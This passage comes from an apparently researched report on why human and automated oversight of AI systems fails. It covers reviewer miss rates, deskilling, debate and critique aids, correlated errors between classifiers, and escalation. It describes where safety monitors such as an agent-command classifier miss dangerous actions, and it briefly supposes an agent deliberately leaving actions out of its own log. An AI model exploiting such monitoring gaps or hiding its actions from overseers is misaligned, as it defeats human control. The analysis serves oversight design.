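Professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

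Part of the effect is a sensible response to rarity, because a reviewer's best cut-off depends on the base rate *b* and the relative cost of a miss, λ. If the average impression of danger is 0 for acceptable items and *d′* for dangerous ones, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

cut-off = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)/(*b*λ)]/*d′*

Take a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who considers both mistakes equally bad:

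| Share of items that are dangerous | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best cut-off | Dangerous items caught | Acceptable items refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

Her ability is the same in all three rows. When dangerous items become rare, she needs a much stronger impression of danger before she refuses one, because almost everything that looks slightly alarming turns out to be harmless. The last row shows that she should return to her old cut-off if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. A reviewer learns how rare violations are from every harmless item she sees, but she may never see how much harm a miss does. If she doesn't, she is likely to set her cut-off too high.

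A higher cut-off isn't the only reason people miss rare targets. They also tend to stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

The rarity of dangerous commands may also help explain why hired testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer of them after 50 or more prompts. Reviewing 50 harmless prompts is tiring, but it also gives testers reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. The published figures can't separate the two effects.

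A person's catch rate, unlike a filter's recall, can fall simply because violations become rarer. Tests with many violations therefore probably overstate the share that the same people would catch at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study the effects of high prevalence. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found only five or six cancers per 1,000 women.

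### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer can catch a system's mistakes only if she can do enough of the task herself, and she may lose that ability if the system does most of the work. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly in doctors. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where 19 experienced specialists had begun to use software that highlights possible growths on the screen.

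The researchers looked only at procedures performed without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The study had no control group, and the later patients who had the procedure without the software may have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a highlight, a habit they could probably break more quickly than they could regain a lost skill.

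This decline is hard to notice while the software is running. In a separate randomised trial, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so specialists may find more adenomas with the software even as their own skill declines. The decline becomes visible when the software fails or misses something, which is when a hospital most needs the specialist's own judgment.

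### Time pressure

Checking an answer takes longer than accepting it, so a deadline makes accepting it more attractive. But the evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, sometimes under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but the experts seemed to rely more heavily on the wrong advice when rushed.

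Wrong advice can mislead people even when they aren't rushed. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than many working reviewers get.

AI prompts can also create time pressure. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. If a clinic expects a fixed number of readings per hour, readers have to make up the extra time on other cases, possibly those the AI hasn't flagged.

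### Prejudice and the employer's interests

Reviewers may also notice what a system is doing and agree with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" systems took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" systems used neither attribute.

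The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from one of the systems. The researchers told those with a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI systems than the generic ones, and they followed neither closely. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the grades still affected their choices. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With a fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With a generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

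Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits how seldom the professionals followed the grades, but the grades could still have done harm. A system that favours men pushes every decision in the same direction, so even a weak influence on each choice can change the overall result. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with or without AI.

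The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. The generic systems predicted performance somewhat better than the fair ones, and most participants would have earned more by always following either kind. So the experiment can't separate prejudice from self-interest. Employers who reward only results create a similar incentive.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest how people handle that conflict at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether decisions had been right. The interviewees were just 13 volunteers, so their answers can't establish how common these attitudes are.

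In another hiring experiment, people followed biased advice more readily. Participants chose three of five candidates with the help of a simulated AI, and their choices reflected its racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Neither experiment involved real jobs.

Fear can have the same effect as loyalty. The EDPS warns that overseers may not override a system's output because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. Sánchez points out that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. A reviewer in that position has reason to choose whichever answer is easier to defend, even if she thinks it is wrong.

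Errors of this kind are hard to prove because people disagree about what the right decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an overseer at a company using a hiring system must accept the developer's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed correct outcome, nobody can show from the decision alone that the system unduly influenced the overseer. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias in court.

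### When explanations help

Explaining a system's answers to reviewers improves oversight only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of a system's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise those figures to 95% and 75%. She now catches only 25% of the system's errors instead of 40%. Her *d′* is about 1.0 in both cases, so the explanations have made her more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

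Explanations seem to help most when a reviewer can quickly check them against something else. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's output conflict with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36% of the time without explanations, and about 17% of the time when the AI highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced its output. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see that it contains only normal tissue. In another small study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists also did better with such aids.

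Explanations are riskier when checking them takes as much work as the original task. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, and a physician can evaluate it only by working through the case herself. Sánchez also notes that many explanation methods only approximate how the system reached its answer. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and a small change to the input can change the explanation. Such an explanation may be persuasive without describing what the system did. For a similar reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's own justifications from the classifier in auto mode.

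An overconfident system's confidence scores carry a similar risk, because a reviewer who trusts them will check too little.

Reviewers may not object to a flawed recommendation even when they are given an accurate explanation of it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic systems showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so participants could see an applicant gain or lose points for being a man or a woman. They still followed these systems as often as the fair ones. All the systems showed such grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have done worse without the grades.

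Explanations also don't help reviewers catch what an AI overlooks, because there is no output to explain. If the AI misses a cancer, it highlights nothing, and the radiologist has no reason to look at that part of the image again.

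## Reviewing work that is too fast or too hard for the reviewer

Even a rested and fair-minded reviewer will fail if an AI system produces more work than she can read, or work she can't judge after reading it. Hiring more reviewers can solve the first problem, at least in principle, but it solves the second only if the new reviewers know more than she does.

### More work than people can read

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. That is slightly less time than volunteers took with the fullest approval prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

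reviewers needed = 1,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3

That requires 8.3 people reviewing without a break. If each one reviews for six hours of an eight-hour shift, the company needs 11 on every shift, and if the agents run day and night, it needs about 47 employees. With only four people reviewing at any moment, it has to leave half of the actions unread or cut the time for each to about 14 seconds.

One software company responded to a similar shortage with less human review and much more automated review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.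 Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level by April 2026.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
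| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. He and colleagues also found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have kept up the same amount of visibly careful reviewing, and the extra work went to quick approvals and to machines. (An approval without comment isn't always careless, since a reviewer may read a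 change closely and find nothing wrong.)

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence about quality, because more lenient reviewers would merge bad changes along with good ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it.

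He and colleagues acknowledge that both rates miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. It is mildly reassuring that developers weren't more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The company had unusually good conditions for adopting AI, including unlimited tool budgets.

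Other projects show less uniform results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that about 80% of pull requests with no traceable AI use received a review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate was below 30%. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment.

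### Reading a random sample

A company that can't read everything can have people read a random sample. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can read 120 of the 1,000 actions each hour. She will miss at least 88% of isolated violations, but she is very likely to find a repeated one. If an agent makes the same mistake 50 times, there is a 99.8% chance that her sample includes at least one instance.

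Sampling also lets the reviewer estimate how often violations happen, but rare violations require very large samples. If one action in 10,000 is unapproved, she will find one about every two working weeks. If she reads *n* actions and finds no violations, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would have to read 30,000 actions without finding any, which would take 250 hours.

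This calculation assumes that she recognises every violation she reads. The experiments on rare targets suggest that she will miss some, because violations are as rare in a random sample as in the full set of actions. If she recognises only half of them, she has to read 60,000 actions. The evidence for sampling is mostly calculations like this one, which the human studies suggest are optimistic.

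The company must also be able to trust the sample. If the agent writes its own activity log, it can accidentally or deliberately leave out an action, which then can't be sampled for review. Separate software therefore has to record what the agent does and choose which actions the reviewer reads.

### When checking is easier than producing

A reviewer doesn't always need to be as capable as the system she reviews. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Formal proofs, such as those in proof-carrying code, are also easier to check than to find, although the reviewer still has to make sure that a proof establishes what she wanted to know.

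Software tests offer a weaker version of the same advantage. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result for the inputs tried, and the expected result may be wrong. When an AI system writes both the program and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research showing that the most common error in generated tests is a wrong expected value, and that such tests tend to record what a program does rather than what its users intended.

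It is also usually easier for a reviewer to check a claim that something has a flaw than a claim that it has none. If an agent reports that a program crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, she can enter such a name and see whether it crashes. If the agent reports that the program is secure, no single test would confirm it, so she has to search for weaknesses herself.

Long arguments are hard to check for a similar reason. Suppose an argument has 40 steps, all of which must hold, and each has a 99% chance of being correct. The whole argument has only a 67% chance of being sound, even though every step looks safe by itself. The reviewer also has to notice considerations that the argument leaves out.

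When a reviewer checks a design, evidence of a flaw may not exist yet. A database may work well for 1,000 customers and fail at a million. To reject the design in time, the reviewer has to foresee the failure, which takes much of the knowledge needed to produce a better design.

Checking work can be harder than producing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites a finding that language models often can't refute a subtly wrong program even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

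Human experts can no longer rely on knowing the answers better than the model. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, reports that experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA, while the leading model in 2026 answers about 94%. It describes the comparison as imperfect. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from about 94% to about 65%.

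### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge an AI system that knows more than they do. They told participants that the system was usually but not always right. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. The model answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

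After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 56% but below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did significantly better when the model's answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model itself had given the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people skilfully.

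The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

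| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research list | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% |

On average, participants who did 20 minutes of research did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer. In both main groups, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have counted every true detail in its explanation as support for the conclusion. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

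Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that AI help holds the best researchers back, but the top two scores show that a person could answer most of the questions without help.

The researchers tested old models, 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were right on only three questions in four. A current model would make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people would find it even harder to do better than copying its answers, and they would have fewer chances to learn when to doubt it. The exact percentages don't carry over to newer models, but those models don't remove confirmation bias, which is a human tendency.

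The results also cast doubt on an earlier, more hopeful study, in which people assisted by a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model tended to do worse. They suspect that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer almost every question that people can.

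### AI-written critiques

One proposed aid is a second AI system that points out flaws in the first one's work. But a reviewer who can't judge the work may not be able to judge the criticism either, unless it leads her to something she can check, such as a line of code that fails when she runs it.

Models trained to criticise code find more bugs than people working without help, according to research summarised in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. The models also report bugs that don't exist. A person working with such a model reports fewer of these than the model alone, so people filter out some of the false criticism.

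More recent evidence comes from the review of scientific papers. Some of the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited AI reviewers with finding discrepancies in a paper's code. One wrote that the human reviewers were very good and that the AI had surpassed them only in checking the code. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar split, with people writing 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or the paper as a whole. At a large AI conference, respondents in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) said AI reviews caught technical mistakes that people had overlooked, but complained of wordiness, misreadings and the potential to mislead decision-makers. These are mostly opinions and comment counts, which don't show how many errors people catch with the help of critiques.

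In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) directly measured how accurately people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually correct, when given different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

People judged about 69% of these sentences correctly unaided, and 73% when they saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence. The evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did not measurably reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall.

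In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and did better unaided than before. Showing them the fact-checker's evidence, which had been the best version of the aid, no longer made a significant difference. Showing them its full output, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. An organisation that introduces such an aid would therefore have to keep testing it as its reviewers improve.

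### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when the debaters are equally capable. If that holds, the judge can rely on the result without trusting either debater.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

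Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply that it had about 92 judges, too few to show clearly that its final accuracy was better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised final accuracy to 65.3%.

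Results from other human studies are less encouraging. One of the aids Jain and colleagues tested was a one-turn debate, which didn't improve accuracy. The two opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which resemble a one-turn debate, helped only when the model was wrong.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would remove the limit of human reading speed, but its effects vary by model. In tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

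### Splitting work into checkable parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge each step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 people. Each person examined ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems and decided whether the solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

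| How the solution appeared | Errors detected | Time per solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| One highlighted step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Lines resembling a computer program | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| A diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

People found more errors in less time. But the solutions had only four to seven steps, and most readers could have solved the problems themselves. Errors were also far more common than in ordinary work, because the researchers drew on a pool of 450 flawed solutions and 50 sound ones. The study is good evidence that presentation affects how well people find errors, but it doesn't show that splitting lets them check work beyond their own ability.

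*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines splitting with disagreement between models. The models reduce their dispute to simpler points that a judge can verify, instead of trying to win. This improved the accuracy of weaker judges by 12.9% on average.

If an AI system does the splitting, the reviewer has to trust that it hasn't left anything out or changed the meaning, but she can test this on a sample. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one factual error and three missing claims in a check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Those texts consisted largely of separate facts, which are easier to split than an argument.

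A faithful split can still direct attention to the wrong places. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into sub-questions made an AI fact-checker less accurate, mainly because some of the questions led it to side issues. Similarly, experts in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues judged that only about 40% of the questions in GPT-4's research lists were likely to help a non-expert. Reviewers who check each part separately can also miss faults that involve more than one part. For example, a lawyer who checks an AI-drafted contract clause by clause may find each one acceptable without noticing that two of them contradict each other.

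## Putting rules, filters and reviewers together

Rules, filters and reviewers each miss some violations, so organisations usually combine them and hope that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, so that the others still work if one fails. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection each one adds.

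### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a rule misses 20% of violations, a filter misses 17% and a reviewer misses 50%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is the product of the miss rates:

0.20 × 0.17 × 0.50 = 1.7%

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. But if they all failed in exactly the same conditions, they would fail together one time in ten, and using all ten would be no safer than using one.

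For any three checks, independent or not, the correct formula is:

P(all miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂′ × *m*₃′

Here *m*₁ is the first check's miss rate, *m*₂′ is the second check's miss rate on violations the first missed, and *m*₃′ is the third check's miss rate on violations the first two missed. If the checks are independent, *m*₂′ and *m*₃′ equal the ordinary miss rates. If the filter misses 40% of what gets past the rule, and the reviewer misses 90% of what gets past both, the combined miss rate is 7.2%, more than four times the first estimate. An organisation that tests each check separately can't tell which figure is right.

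### What the testers would have added to the classifier

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides a rare measurement of this overlap, because auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved. The testers refused 143, six of which the classifier allowed. Both therefore caught the same 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither caught 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

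| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

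A difference that large would rarely arise by chance if all the commands were different, but the announcement doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were only a few, most of the classifier's misses could be the same command shown to many testers.

The testers' 86% miss rate, more than the overlap, explains why they would have added so little. Even if the errors had been independent, the pair would have caught about 953 commands, or 90.5%.

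If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to review about a million prompts to encounter 1,053 dangerous commands. That is roughly 175,000 prompts for each of the six extra catches.

These totals are hypothetical, because the testers and the classifier worked separately. Testers who knew that a classifier was also checking might have read less carefully. In auto mode, actions the classifier allows run without human approval, so all six commands would have run.

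### Why different checks miss the same violations

Some violations are harder than others for every check. Suppose half of all violations are easy and each of two checks misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 38%. Each check then misses 20% overall, so multiplication predicts that 4% will get past both. The true figure is nearly twice as high:

½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² = 7.2%

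The only link between the two checks in this example is that the same cases are difficult for both. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently written programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that such programs did not fail independently.

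Yang tested the assumption on checks for AI agents by running a set of 174 rules and four language models over 1,119 agent actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

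The number of violations that both the rules and the model missed was close to what multiplying their miss rates predicts, but the two models both missed nearly five times as many as predicted. Using models from different companies hardly helped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also make more similar errors. A second model's opinion may therefore become less useful as models improve.

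Yang's result for rules is encouraging but limited. He detected no overlap between the rules and the models, but he couldn't establish from his data that they were independent. The rules come from his own software, and he tuned or extended them using many of the test actions. They missed 53% of violations in a third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky scripts, every check missed most cases, and the rules and models overlapped much more. The test included no human reviewers and no attacker who adapted to the checks.

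The study also shows that a check's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but any three of the models together already caught everything those rules caught.

Engineers who design redundant equipment account for shared causes of failure with a "beta factor", the probability that whatever disables one component will disable the others too. If the beta factor were 5% in Dung and Mai's example, all ten techniques would fail together at least once in 200 times, instead of once in ten billion. An eleventh technique exposed to the same cause wouldn't lower that figure.

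One possible shared cause is that the same kind of model does the work and checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about this in software development where AI systems write, defend and test the code. Claude Code's agent and classifier are usually both Claude models, so they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way the agent's mistake could spread, but both models may still make the same mistake independently.

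### Whether people and AI do better together

A person and an AI system could in principle make a better pair than two models, because they have different strengths. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

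| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. But when the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

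In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many organisations arrange oversight this way. But results varied widely between experiments, most of which measured general performance rather than harm. An overseer who stops one disastrous payment and needlessly delays 50 harmless ones lowers overall accuracy but may still be worth having.

Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues note that the analysis found no clear overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 newer papers on generative AI and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only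 30 at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. That is only an association, but it offers some support for giving people the cases the AI handles badly.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

With escalation, the filter allows actions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a person. If it handles 9,600 of 10,000 actions and escalates 400, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs just over three hours, instead of the 83 hours it would take to review all 10,000.

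If the reviewer would correct any error, escalating a case is worthwhile when:

probability that the filter is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review

That probability is hard to estimate because many models are overconfident. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict whether a language model had classified a post or video correctly. The second model used the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. Those reports also help decide who should handle the case, since a senior reviewer can deal with ambiguous evidence but someone has to rewrite an unclear policy.

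Bachar and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, such as escalating a case when the model's two likeliest answers have similar probabilities. The paper's published scores imply these results for two of the models:

| Test | Method | Cases sent to a person | Model errors among them | Model errors nobody reviews |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini, about 900 text cases | Simple | 331 | 117 | 33 |
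| | Learned | 148 | 105 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about 300 videos | Simple | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| | Learned | 20 | 8 | 37 |

In the first test, the learned method cut the reviewers' workload by more than half, but 12 more errors went unreviewed. In the second, it cut the workload by 78%, and 37 of the model's 45 errors went unreviewed. The paper still reports a 22% cost saving in the second test because it assumes that an error costs only about 1.6 times as much as a review. That ratio might be reasonable for a misplaced advertisement, but it would be worth reviewing far more cases for an agent that can delete a database.

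The calculation also depends on reviewers correcting every error they receive. If they instead corrected 70% of the errors and wrongly overturned 10% of the correct verdicts, about 90 of the final decisions in the first test would be wrong with the simple method and 81 with the learned one. The learned method does better here because it sends reviewers far fewer correct verdicts that they could overturn.

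Reviewers can't fix errors the AI makes with high confidence if the filter never sends them those cases, however good the reviewers are. More reliable confidence scores can help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AI systems that were all 66% accurate, and the combination was more likely to do better than either alone when the AI's confidence more clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Some errors will still get high confidence scores, so someone has to check cases the filter didn't escalate to find them.

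Evaluations that count every escalation as a catch can hide weak reviewers. One model in Yang's study escalated 47 of the 560 cases it should have blocked to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. If reviewers refused half of the escalated cases, the true miss rate would be 5.6%.

Escalation also changes what reviewers expect to find. In the first test by Bachar and colleagues, the model was wrong in about 17% of all cases but in 71% of the cases that the learned method escalated. A reviewer who mostly sees wrong verdicts might start overturning verdicts out of habit.

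When violations are rare, a reviewer should catch a larger share of them if a filter makes them more common in her queue. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who considered both kinds of mistake equally bad caught 10% of dangerous items when they made up 1% of her queue. If escalation raised their share to 10%, she would catch 46%. But a filter escalates the cases that are hard for it to classify, and these may be hard for her too. If her *d′* fell to 1 on these cases, she would catch less than 5%.

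### False alarms and the final say

Each extra check that can stop an action also adds false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 actions with 100 violations, one check caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable actions. Two such checks with independent errors would perform as follows:

| Actions stopped when | Violations caught | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
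| The single check flags them | 90 | 9,999 |
| Either of two checks flags them | 99 | 19,898 |
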